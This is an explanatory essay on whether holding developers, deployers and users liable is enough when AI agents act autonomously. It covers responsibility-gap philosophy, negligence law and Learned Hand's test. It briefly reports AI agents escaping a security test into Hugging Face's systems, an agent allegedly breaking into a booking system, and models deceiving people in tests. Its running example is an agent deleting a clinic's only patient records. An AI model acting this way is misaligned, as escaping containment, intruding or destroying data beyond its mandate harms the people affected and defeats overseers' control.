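# Is Holding Humans Accountable Enough When AI Systems Act on Their Own?

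## The claim, and the legal terms needed to test it

Legal accountability for AI is the set of rules that make people or companies answer for harm done by an AI system. Until recently, those rules could assume that a person gives a command, the software carries it out, and either the person or the software's maker answers for the result. That assumption fits AI agents badly. These are AI systems that take actions, such as running code, spending money or sending messages, to reach a goal that someone gave them. Models from the large American AI companies Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are gaining access to more websites, accounts and other working systems, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

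Several senior officials in Washington concluded that the old rules need little change. They reason that humans build and start the agent, so holding those humans liable can address any harm that follows. This claim has a narrow and a wide version, and much of the public argument has confused the two. Knowing what a person gives up by using an agent helps to separate them.

### What a person hands over

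A firm that pays too much for the servers it rents from a cloud provider might use an ordinary tool to find savings. An engineer opens the tool's cost report, spots a server that looks idle, asks a colleague about it and deletes it. The tool supplies the figures, but the engineer decides which server to delete and carries out the deletion.

Suppose a finance manager tells an AI agent to cut the cloud bill by 30% before Friday, and gives it an administrator's password. The manager has set the goal, the deadline and the access, and the agent chooses the rest. It might switch to smaller servers, cancel a support contract, move data to a cheaper provider or delete files that nobody has opened for a year, and it might take several hundred such steps in an afternoon. On Thursday it deletes an archive containing the only copy of patient records that the firm was storing for a clinic. Nobody had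 told the agent to delete the records, and nobody had told it not to, because nobody had considered that it might.

Here, "delegated autonomy" refers to this arrangement, in which a person or company sets a goal and grants access, and the AI system chooses the steps without approval of each one. The manager could have foreseen that the agent would delete something, but could hardly have known which archive it would delete or that the archive would matter. Checking each step is difficult because a manager who had to approve several hundred would save little by using the agent. Reviewing the steps afterwards may not help much either. Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes in Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) a task that one agent splits among thousands of specialised subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain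 of decisions.

Humans still make many decisions in such cases, but they make them earlier and in more general terms. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa distinguishes an agent's instructions from its access and argues that access usually determines how much damage it can do. In the cloud example, the sentence about the 30% was an instruction, and the password gave the agent access. A password with narrower permissions would have protected the clinic's records whatever the agent tried.

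Different parties make these decisions. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to work in a product or business, and the user gives it a particular task. Here the developer is the AI company that made the agent, the deployer is the firm, and the user is the finance manager. Real cases can involve more parties, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or another business that customised it, and the stakes can be much lower. In an Australian case that Axios reports, a man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone else to make room for him.

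### The narrow claim and the wide claim

The narrow claim is that making humans and companies liable after harm occurs is enough to govern AI harms. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued for this approach at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He doubted that a new AI agency would work, because industries tend to capture the agencies that oversee them, and asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a witness at the same hearing, replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the exchange.

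The wide claim is that rules of any kind, before or after harm, are enough even if they bind only humans and companies. It includes everything in the narrow claim and adds advance duties, such as those a company might have to test its agents, obtain a licence, or report accidents to a regulator. A law requiring developers to build an off switch would also count, since the duty falls on the developer. The wide claim excludes any rule addressed to the AI system itself, as if the system could hold duties or pay debts of its own.

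Liability is one kind of rule that binds humans and companies, so the narrow claim implies the wide one, but the wide claim can still be true if the narrow one is false. Suppose the clinic's lawsuit would take eight years and the firm would be bankrupt by then. That would be strong evidence against relying on lawsuits, but it wouldn't show that a rule requiring backups would have failed if an inspector had enforced it in advance. Evidence against the wide claim would be a harm that no duty on any person or company could have prevented or put right. A possible example would be harm from an agent that keeps running with no owner whom a court or regulator can reach.

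People make the mistake in both directions. Marcus supports liability, but he complains that some investors and commentators call for it and then treat that call as an argument against regulation. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, as saying that cars, planes, drugs and financial services combine government standards, verification, incident reporting and liability. Her list fairly describes what a believer in the wide claim might want. The opposite mistake is to show that lawsuits are too slow and conclude that governing humans cannot work.

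### Who holds it

The most prominent statement came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026. He said the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He urged members not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). Days later he told CNBC that humans, not AI, are responsible for the technology's risks, and that the Hugging Face incident was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

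Bessent's answer perhaps didn't quite fit the proposal he was responding to. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published an essay that called on AI companies to slow down and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The waiver would have given relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, but would not have excused anyone from paying for harm. Still, Bessent's worry about exemptions had some basis, because OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would limit liability for harms from AI, as FedScoop also notes.

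David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made a similar argument that same month. In a post addressed to Anthropic and OpenAI, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, he wrote, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." According to Constantin's summary in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), Sacks believes that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

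Sacks's full position fits the wide claim better, although the post alone sounds like the narrow one. He told Bloomberg on 14 September that he would accept some limited regulation, including transparency and audit standards, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. The interview appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). His position goes beyond liability because an audit standard applies before anyone is harmed.

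Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, objected at a Reuters event on 25 September to describing AI agents as if they were people. He regards such language as a way for companies to escape liability for outcomes they caused. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he argued, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story". Both remarks are in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals.

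The finance manager told the agent to cut the bill, and it did. It is much less clear whether this amounted to telling it to delete the clinic's records, and Ferguson's sentence does not settle that question. But he refuses to treat the agent as an independent actor, which rules out blaming the agent alone.

Ferguson's position is also more provisional than the slogan suggests. He does not think this is the time for new laws, but he allows that it might come if product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient. He took a similar view two years earlier when, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from the agency's action against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that penalising a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers. Zweifel-Keegan reads this as scepticism about using consumer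 law before anybody has demonstrated harm, which is close in spirit to the narrow claim.

It is hard to find a senior official who holds the narrow claim in its pure form. Hawley, who once asked why lawsuits would not be enough, now wants both liability and regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. But even the administration asked for more than lawsuits in October, when its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any damage. The narrow claim is still worth testing because liability under existing law is much of what remains at the federal level while Congress has not agreed on anything else.

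### Four jobs for accountability

People who call for accountability usually want it to do several things at once. A rule can do one of them well and another hardly at all, so later sections apply the same four tests to each legal device.

Accountability should first establish who must answer. The clinic needs a name to put on its complaint, and the public may want to know whose decision was at fault. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley imagined agents crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank, and insisted that the people who made the product should be responsible. There may not always be a fitting person to name, and philosophers call the apparent absence of one a responsibility gap.

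Bessent was talking about deterrence. A company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks, test for them and build protections before it releases a product. Who receives the money makes little difference to deterrence.

For compensation, by contrast, the recipient matters most. A fine that the firm pays to the government may frighten other firms into keeping backups, but the clinic gets nothing from it. An insurance payment can fully cover the clinic's losses without changing the firm's habits.

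The last job is to prevent harm that cannot be repaired. Money can pay for a new storage system, but it cannot bring back a patient who died because a doctor could not see an allergy in the missing records. The most extreme case is human extinction, the subject of the warnings Bessent was responding to on CNBC. Pringle reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at no more than 10% and described it as "low". Nobody would be left to sue or be sued after such a disaster. Any help accountability can offer with irreparable harm has to come before the harm happens.

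### The legal terms

Most of the terms that follow come from civil law, in which a person who has suffered a loss (the claimant) sues for money.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The clinic would have to show what a careful firm would have done, such as keeping a second copy of the records, and that this would have prevented the loss.

Under *strict liability*, whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. The claimant must still prove that the defendant caused the harm. According to Stanciuc, Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would hold AI developers strictly liable.

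*Product liability* makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by a defective product. The defect may be in how the product was made, how it was designed, or a failure to warn buyers. Lawyers often class product liability as a form of strict liability, but the claimant has to prove the defect. In the European Union, standalone software counts as a product under product liability rules from 9 December 2026, as Constantin notes.

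*Vicarious liability* is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to the wrongdoer. The usual example is employment. If a driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making a delivery, the driver's employer must pay even if it chose and trained the driver well.

*Enterprise liability* is the principle that a business should bear the losses its activity typically causes. It mostly serves to justify other rules, such as strict and vicarious liability, and is less often something a claimant can sue under directly. Under this principle, if selling cost-cutting agents regularly leads to lost files, the price of the agents should cover those losses.

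Many crimes require that a person knew or meant what was done. This is the *intent requirement*, or *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). Zweifel-Keegan explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer without permission. Recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, is a lower standard than intention. A bill Hawley announced in September 2026 would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

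*Advance regulation* means duties that apply before harm occurs, such as testing, licensing, reporting or approval. At the September hearing Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended compulsory evaluations while companies develop and use models internally. He also wanted companies to preserve the agents' written reasoning so investigators could trace what the agents did. Roll Call reports that another of Hawley's bills would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI. The duties Hobbhahn proposed would fall on companies, so someone who rejects the narrow claim can support his proposal and still hold the wide claim.

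## Can people be blamed for what an AI system decides?

When Bessent called the Hugging Face intrusion the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", he could have meant that the managers should pay for the damage, that they should explain it, or that they had done something wrong. The law can often require payment without settling whether someone owes an explanation or did wrong. Blame is harder to settle because most people think it unfair to blame someone for something they could neither foresee nor stop. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether AI systems cause harms of that kind. Much of the dispute is about what a person controls when they switch a system on.

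### The argument from learning machines

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary rule that a machine's operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manufacturer said it would, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is to blame. On this account, the maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do.

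Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how difficult each stretch was, and uses this record to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound, and that the vehicle chose its route from experience it gathered after landing. As numbered premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

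1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose otherwise.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they lack that control.
3. Its operators lack that control too.
4. Neither the machine itself nor anyone else is a fit target for blame.
5. So for some of the harm that such machines cause, nobody deserves blame.

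Matthias supports the second premise with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct every line. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, and its designers find out what it will do mainly by testing it. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so they must make errors. For example, the lifts in an office tower might need to keep experimenting as the crowds change, and one of them might strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Supervision does not solve the problem, since people often build these machines for places where no supervisor is available, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote district with no pathologist.

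The cloud agent from the previous section may not learn while in use, but the finance manager could hardly have predicted that it would delete that particular archive. The third premise therefore seems to apply to agents as well.

Two of Matthias's footnotes matter a good deal. In one, he says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, so he moves from "nobody deserves blame" to "nobody can be liable" with little argument. In the other, he writes that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so is no useful answer to the question of responsibility. Several of his critics think that statistical knowledge of this sort is most of the answer.

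### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws to them. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached a harsher conclusion about weapons. He imagines that an aircraft directed by an AI system deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system has full information and a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it.

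The programmers are at fault if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk by using it. A system that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

He thinks the commanding officer is a more plausible person to blame. He grants that if the weapon were merely unpredictable, the officer would be responsible for it, as for artillery shells that land off target. But he thinks an autonomous weapon is different because it selects its own targets, so at some point the officer's order no longer determines what happens. He concedes that the exact nature of the weapon's freedom remains "somewhat mysterious".

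The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. An army could dock its wages or destroy it, but for Sparrow this would be punishment only if the machine suffered, and in a way that might satisfy a victim's grieving relative. Making AI systems legal persons would not make them able to suffer this way. A machine that could would have moral claims of its own, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war in place of soldiers. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control and too immature to blame.

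Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. His conclusion depends on a further premise, that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death in it. He regards this as the least that an army owes its enemies, and says that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Blaming the officer by default would meet this requirement, but it would be unfair to the officer.

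The extra premise is about war, and it is not obvious that it applies to software that trims cloud bills. In civilian life, people accept some accidents for which nobody is to blame. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle by radio, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and the public bears the cost. The concession about artillery may matter more for commercial agents. By Sparrow's reasoning, if an agent is autonomous only in the sense that it is unpredictable, the person who chose to use it is responsible for the result.

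### Four gaps

Both arguments are mainly about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) count blame as one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing, and they do not think machine learning is always the cause.

A *culpability gap* is the absence of anyone to blame. For example, when an automated car crashes, a driver, a carmaker, two software suppliers, a licensing agency and the other drivers whose data trained the system may all have contributed, but none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. Large bureaucracies produced similar cases long before AI, and political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

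A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is right and nobody has done anything wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a *public accountability gap* when the person who cannot explain is a public official. They cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which describes how some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits. When the software made mistakes, contractors could not or would not say why.

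The *active responsibility gap* is about what people do before harm happens. A manager at a technology company may believe that her product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy are not her concern. A soldier may know the laws of war and still break them with a new AI weapon because of poor training or pressure from superiors.

In the case of the clinic's lost records, a good log could show which step deleted the archive and what led the agent to it. That would go a long way towards closing the accountability gap, but it would leave open whether anyone was at fault. Ferguson's remark that audit trails tell the real story applies better to explaining what happened than to assigning blame. Advance regulation can most directly address the active responsibility gap, for instance by requiring a named person to check an agent's permissions before it starts.

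### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher cites psychological experiments in which people matched punishments to the offender's blameworthiness, sometimes after saying that they favoured deterrence. He argues that robots will cause more harm as they take on more work, and that victims will look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. Often they will find nobody, because the robot lacks the mental capacities that blame requires and its makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk. Any remaining fault is spread thinly across a large team. The *retribution gap* is this mismatch between the wish to punish and the lack of a proper target.

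A strict believer in retribution might object that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but the gap he means is between the punishment people want and the punishment they can justly have. He worries that people whose desire to punish goes unmet may lose respect for courts that cannot name a culprit, or turn on a scapegoat, such as a programmer or the human operator nearest to the accident.

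The machine might also become the scapegoat. In the experiments Danaher reviews, people put more blame on robots that looked human and less on robots that explained what they were doing. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to build humanlike robots that don't explain themselves. Ferguson similarly complains that talking about agents as people lets companies escape blame.

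It is less clear how angry the public would be about harm that was nobody's fault. Danaher points to the calls to punish individual bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, when fines on their companies satisfied few people. But much of the public believed those bankers had done wrong. The example shows that people dislike seeing culprits hide behind a company, which isn't quite the same as being unable to accept that nobody is to blame.

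### Is choosing to deploy a form of control?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts the first premise, that responsibility requires control, but denies the third, that operators lack it. By his definition, you control an outcome if there is an order you could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if you gave the order and would not occur if you didn't.

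Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. While out of contact, it bombs one group. The officer controls whether people in the region face this risk, because the drone would not fly without the order, but not whether that group dies, because in a similar situation the drone might have picked another target or none. Himmelreich compares the officer to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Hardly anyone would excuse the killer for not controlling which captive dies.

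Unlike the killer, the officer may not mean harm, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain-rescue leader who sends rangers to reach an injured climber, knowing the risks. The climber and a ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, but may deserve no blame for it.

This case also shows the limits of the reply, which identifies someone who must answer for taking a risk but doesn't establish that this person is blameworthy. Himmelreich leaves open when a commander would be blameworthy, and how improbable a harm can be and still belong to the risk the commander took. The finance manager surely knew that the agent might delete something useful, but whether destroying a clinic's only patient records falls within that risk or counts as a freak event depends largely on how broadly one describes the risk.

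A more radical reply rejects the first premise's demand for control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a 2025 Cambridge University Press handbook, describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure but had known the risk, weighed it and driven anyway, which the chapter treats as enough for responsibility. The same reasoning applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. The chapter also uses the example of a child soldier, but reaches the opposite conclusion to Sparrow. If an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. That seems the more natural reaction, and it weakens the claim that blaming a commander for an uncontrolled weapon must be unfair.

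However, the first premise also requires knowledge, and the 2025 chapter keeps that requirement. It accepts that a gap may remain when nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences. Whether one does depends largely on how specific the foresight has to be. Anyone can foresee that an AI agent might do some damage. If that were enough, every user could be blamed for everything an agent did, however careful they were. Danaher rejects a similar proposal, to treat the release of any highly autonomous machine as reckless, because it would be unfair to designers and because nobody judges the makers of other useful devices that way. But if people must foresee something close to the actual harm, a gap remains for any sufficiently novel accident.

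Other philosophers try to trace blame back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but did have control when deciding to drink. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) lists Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among those who have used such reasoning to question whether responsibility gaps are possible. Like Himmelreich's reply, this reasoning denies that operators lack the relevant control. But the comparison with drunk driving makes the argument look stronger than it is, because drinking before a drive is already wrong, whereas putting a well-tested agent to a sensible use generally is not. Even if blame can always be traced back to a free choice, that choice may not be blameworthy.

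Tigard also attacks the fourth premise. He argues that our ordinary ways of holding others to account extend to AI systems, because people can impose sanctions on a system and correct it until it behaves better. These measures may well prevent further harm, but they do little for the relative in Sparrow's example, who wants someone to condemn the harm already done.

### Living with a gap, or closing it by choice

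Königs asks why it should be a problem if the argument succeeds and some harms leave nobody to blame. This question challenges the assumption that the conclusion is alarming without denying any of the four premises. The 2025 chapter develops the idea by considering the purposes of blame. One is to stop the wrong from happening again, which a programmer may achieve by repairing the system. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can do even when nobody is to blame.

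Both substitutes seem incomplete. A programmer needs a reason to make the repair, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect people who can regularly escape blame to take less care in the first place. A family that has buried a son with full honours may still want to know who sent the drone.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend a more demanding form of acceptance. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and society tolerates this as long as the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would similarly accept AI if its makers keep the risk as low as the technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it needs to prove, because engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while the dispute is over whether anyone can set comparable standards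 for AI.

Maximilian Kiener suggests that people can take on responsibility they would not otherwise have. The head of a company might declare before a launch that she will answer for whatever the agent does, much as one makes a promise. Kiener can accept everything Matthias says about makers and operators, but he rejects the first premise's assumption that control is the only source of responsibility. His proposal leaves unclear why anyone would volunteer and what happens when nobody does. It is also doubtful that a declaration can make the company head deserve blame, rather than just owe an explanation and an apology.

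The law could impose such a role instead of waiting for volunteers. Danaher considers making senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops, with the rule announced in advance so that people know about it before they enter the business. He is wary of this idea because of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was tried and executed for crimes that his troops committed in the Philippines, even though communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

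In 2022 Danaher went further and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because a machine can spare people the psychological burden of tragic choices. Munch and colleagues extend the argument to cases that involve neither. They imagine a government office that decides who receives financial aid, where human officials and an AI system would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. If the officials decide, some of them become responsible for wrongly refusing help, and that is bad for them even if nobody ever finds out. Similarly, they say, a parent whose daughter is in hospital after a fight should hope that she didn't start it, even if no one will ever know who did.

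This reply accepts the premises and the conclusion, and denies only that the conclusion is bad in every respect. Munch and colleagues claim only that there is one reason in favour of gaps, which other reasons may outweigh. This is little comfort to the rejected applicants. The assumption of equal accuracy also leaves out a common reason for wanting responsible officials, that people who expect to answer for their mistakes may check their work more carefully.

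*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) treats the same relief as a danger. It warns that confidence scores and validation procedures can become a "moral car wash" for military leaders, who come to experience violence as technically authorised and no longer as their own. It proposes reasserting the responsibilities of human command, without banning military AI or writing ethical frameworks for machines. This doesn't fully answer Matthias, since a commander can take full responsibility for the decision to use a system and still not have foreseen a particular strike. But it identifies a risk that the case for welcome gaps tends to miss, which is that people may hand over a decision to escape the guilt of making it.

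### Payment without blame

A version of the cloud example in which nobody was careless can show how far blame and liability differ. Suppose the firm lets the agent delete only files marked as duplicates, keeps a backup of the clinic's archive, and tests the agent on dummy data for a month. The agent then merges two storage accounts to save a fee. The merger marks the archive and its backup as duplicates of each other, and the agent deletes both. Assume that no competent engineer would have expected this.

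On Matthias's premises, nobody deserves blame, and even the 2025 chapter would allow that there may be a gap. But it doesn't follow that nobody can be liable. Under strict liability, the firm would owe the clinic compensation, and a court would not need to find that anyone foresaw the loss. Danaher thinks the retribution gap is hard to close, but he considers gaps in compensation fairly easy to fill with strict liability, vicarious liability or a public insurance fund.

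Compensation alone would still not be enough. If a patient died because of the missing records, an insurer might pay the family without anyone reading the agent's logs. The family would have no explanation or apology, and the firm could treat the payment as a running cost and never ask whether an agent should be deleting files near medical archives.

The law can recover part of this without blaming someone who isn't at fault. Like Himmelreich's rescue leader, the firm's managers can owe the family an explanation of why they took the risk, and a rule could require them to keep the logs and give that explanation. But the law cannot fairly punish people who don't deserve it. A gap in blame is therefore weak evidence against either the narrow or the wide claim, except where a legal rule itself depends on somebody's fault.

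Many such rules do, and most real cases will be messier than this one. In the original version of the story, the manager gave the agent an administrator's password and nobody checked whether the clinic's archive was the only copy. That looks careless, but it would probably not justify retribution in Danaher's sense, which he reserves for people who intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. A civil negligence claim would require less fault.

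## Negligence: liability for carelessness

If the clinic in the cloud example sues the firm for negligence, it asks a court to treat the broad password and the missing backup as a legal wrong. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than broken contracts) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Much of the narrow claim therefore depends on how well negligence law works when agents cause harm.

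The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that courts compensate that kind of harm. An AI agent's autonomy makes some of these much harder to prove than others.

### Duty, and the losses it leaves out

Anyone whose conduct could physically injure others generally owes them reasonable care. According to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), software developers also have specific duties to build reliable software and to tell users how to rely on it safely. A business that deploys an agent owes a duty because of its relationship to the victim, not because it deployed the agent. A doctor, for example, owes a patient care whether or not software helps with the diagnosis.

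The clinic can easily show that the firm owed it a duty of care, because the firm had agreed to store its records. Suing the developer is harder because the clinic never dealt with the developer. A court might first have to decide whether deleted files are damaged property or only a financial loss.

The difference matters because negligence law gives strangers little protection against purely financial loss. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to compensate a lender that had relied on a careless audit, because the accountants had no special relationship with the lender. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making clever-sounding remarks about the market. If someone buys shares on the parrot's word and loses money, the trader owes nothing. He points out that the same rule would protect a developer that carelessly released an AI sales agent that then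 cheated customers.

Fraud used to require a person who meant to deceive, so judges dealt with it mainly through rules about deliberate wrongs. An agent can now do something very like fraud without any human intending it, and neither those rules nor the rules on negligence cover the victim. Ramakrishnan finds a similar gap when an agent keeps entering a company's online database. The agent destroys nothing, but the company spends heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself, and it cannot recover that money under existing tort law. The victim of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could face this problem if its main loss was the cost of investigating.

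### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, so a defendant might adapt Matthias's argument from unpredictability and plead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Herbosch thinks this misreads the rule, which requires only that the category of harm was foreseeable. The finance manager need not have foreseen the loss of that particular archive, only that a cost-cutting agent might delete something valuable. A company that runs a hacking test in a contained environment has presumably foreseen that the agent might get out, since the containment is there to prevent that.

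This does not make every user liable for everything an agent does. Even when a kind of harm is foreseeable, the court still has to decide how much care was reasonable, and a defendant who took that much care is not liable for negligence.

Herbosch's reply works best for systems with a narrow job. A diagnostic tool may give a wrong analysis and an automated car may crash, and those harms are easy to list in advance. He accepts that more autonomous systems might one day cause a kind of harm that nobody foresaw. Ramakrishnan, writing a year later, describes models that already work as programmers, researchers and customer-service staff, so Herbosch's exception probably matters more now than when he wrote. But safety research keeps adding to what a developer can foresee. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer could hardly call fraud by its agent a surprise, since researchers have already observed models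 deceiving people in tests.

The lawsuits so far suggest that developers doubt they can avoid liability by arguing that their models are unpredictable. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the estate of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that a chatbot encouraged him, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. A California statute from 2025 forbids defendants to use an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

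### Learned Hand's test

The best-known formula for how much care is enough comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

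The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L.

Suppose a check on an agent would cost $50,000 and would cut the chance of a $10 million loss from 2% to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $200,000 to $100,000. Omitting the check would be careless, because it costs less than the $100,000 of expected harm it prevents. If the check cost $150,000, omitting it would be reasonable, even though the full expected loss is $200,000, because the check would prevent only half of that loss.

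Hand put no numbers into the formula and said no general rule could settle when an attendant's absence was careless. The attendant had to go ashore sometimes, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless there was an excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

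The original cloud example hardly requires any arithmetic. Keeping a second copy of the archive or using a password with narrower permissions would have taken very little money or effort, so even a small chance of losing patient records would justify either precaution. Approving every step by hand would have taken far more. Under the test, the manager may therefore be excused for not watching every step but still be at fault for the choice of password.

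Herbosch applies the same reasoning to developers. More training and testing will usually improve an agent, but at some point the next improvement costs more than the harm it prevents. An agent's mistakes therefore don't prove that its developer was careless. The seriousness of the mistakes matters as well as their number. Missing a tumour on a scan may do far more damage than raising a false alarm, though a tool that raises too many false alarms is useless. If developers can't remove the errors at reasonable cost, they should at least warn deployers about them. Deployers, in turn, should choose an agent that suits the task and supervise it.

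### When nobody can estimate the probability

The risk from a new agent is hard to estimate because the agent has no track record, whereas harbour workers in 1944 had seen plenty of barges break loose. Suppose experts put the risk of the $10 million loss anywhere between 0.1% and 4%, and the $50,000 check would halve that risk. The check would then reduce the expected loss by $5,000 on the lowest estimate and by $200,000 on the highest, so whether skipping it is careless depends on which estimate is used.

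The claimant has to persuade the court only that the original risk was above 1%, because above that level the check is worth its cost. But the claimant carries the burden of proof and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, so ignorance about the risk tends to favour the company that created it.

The threshold is lower for very large losses. If the possible loss is $10 billion, the same check is worth its price at any risk above 0.001%, and few people would insist that a powerful new agent is safer than that. The formula is less useful for an expensive precaution, such as delaying a release for a year, because the answer again depends on a probability that nobody knows.

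A claimant can also argue that the defendant should have found out. Testing is a precaution, and a developer that skipped a cheap test can hardly use its ignorance of the result as a defense. In practice, juries also have more freedom than the formula suggests. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and the instruction doesn't mention probabilities or costs.

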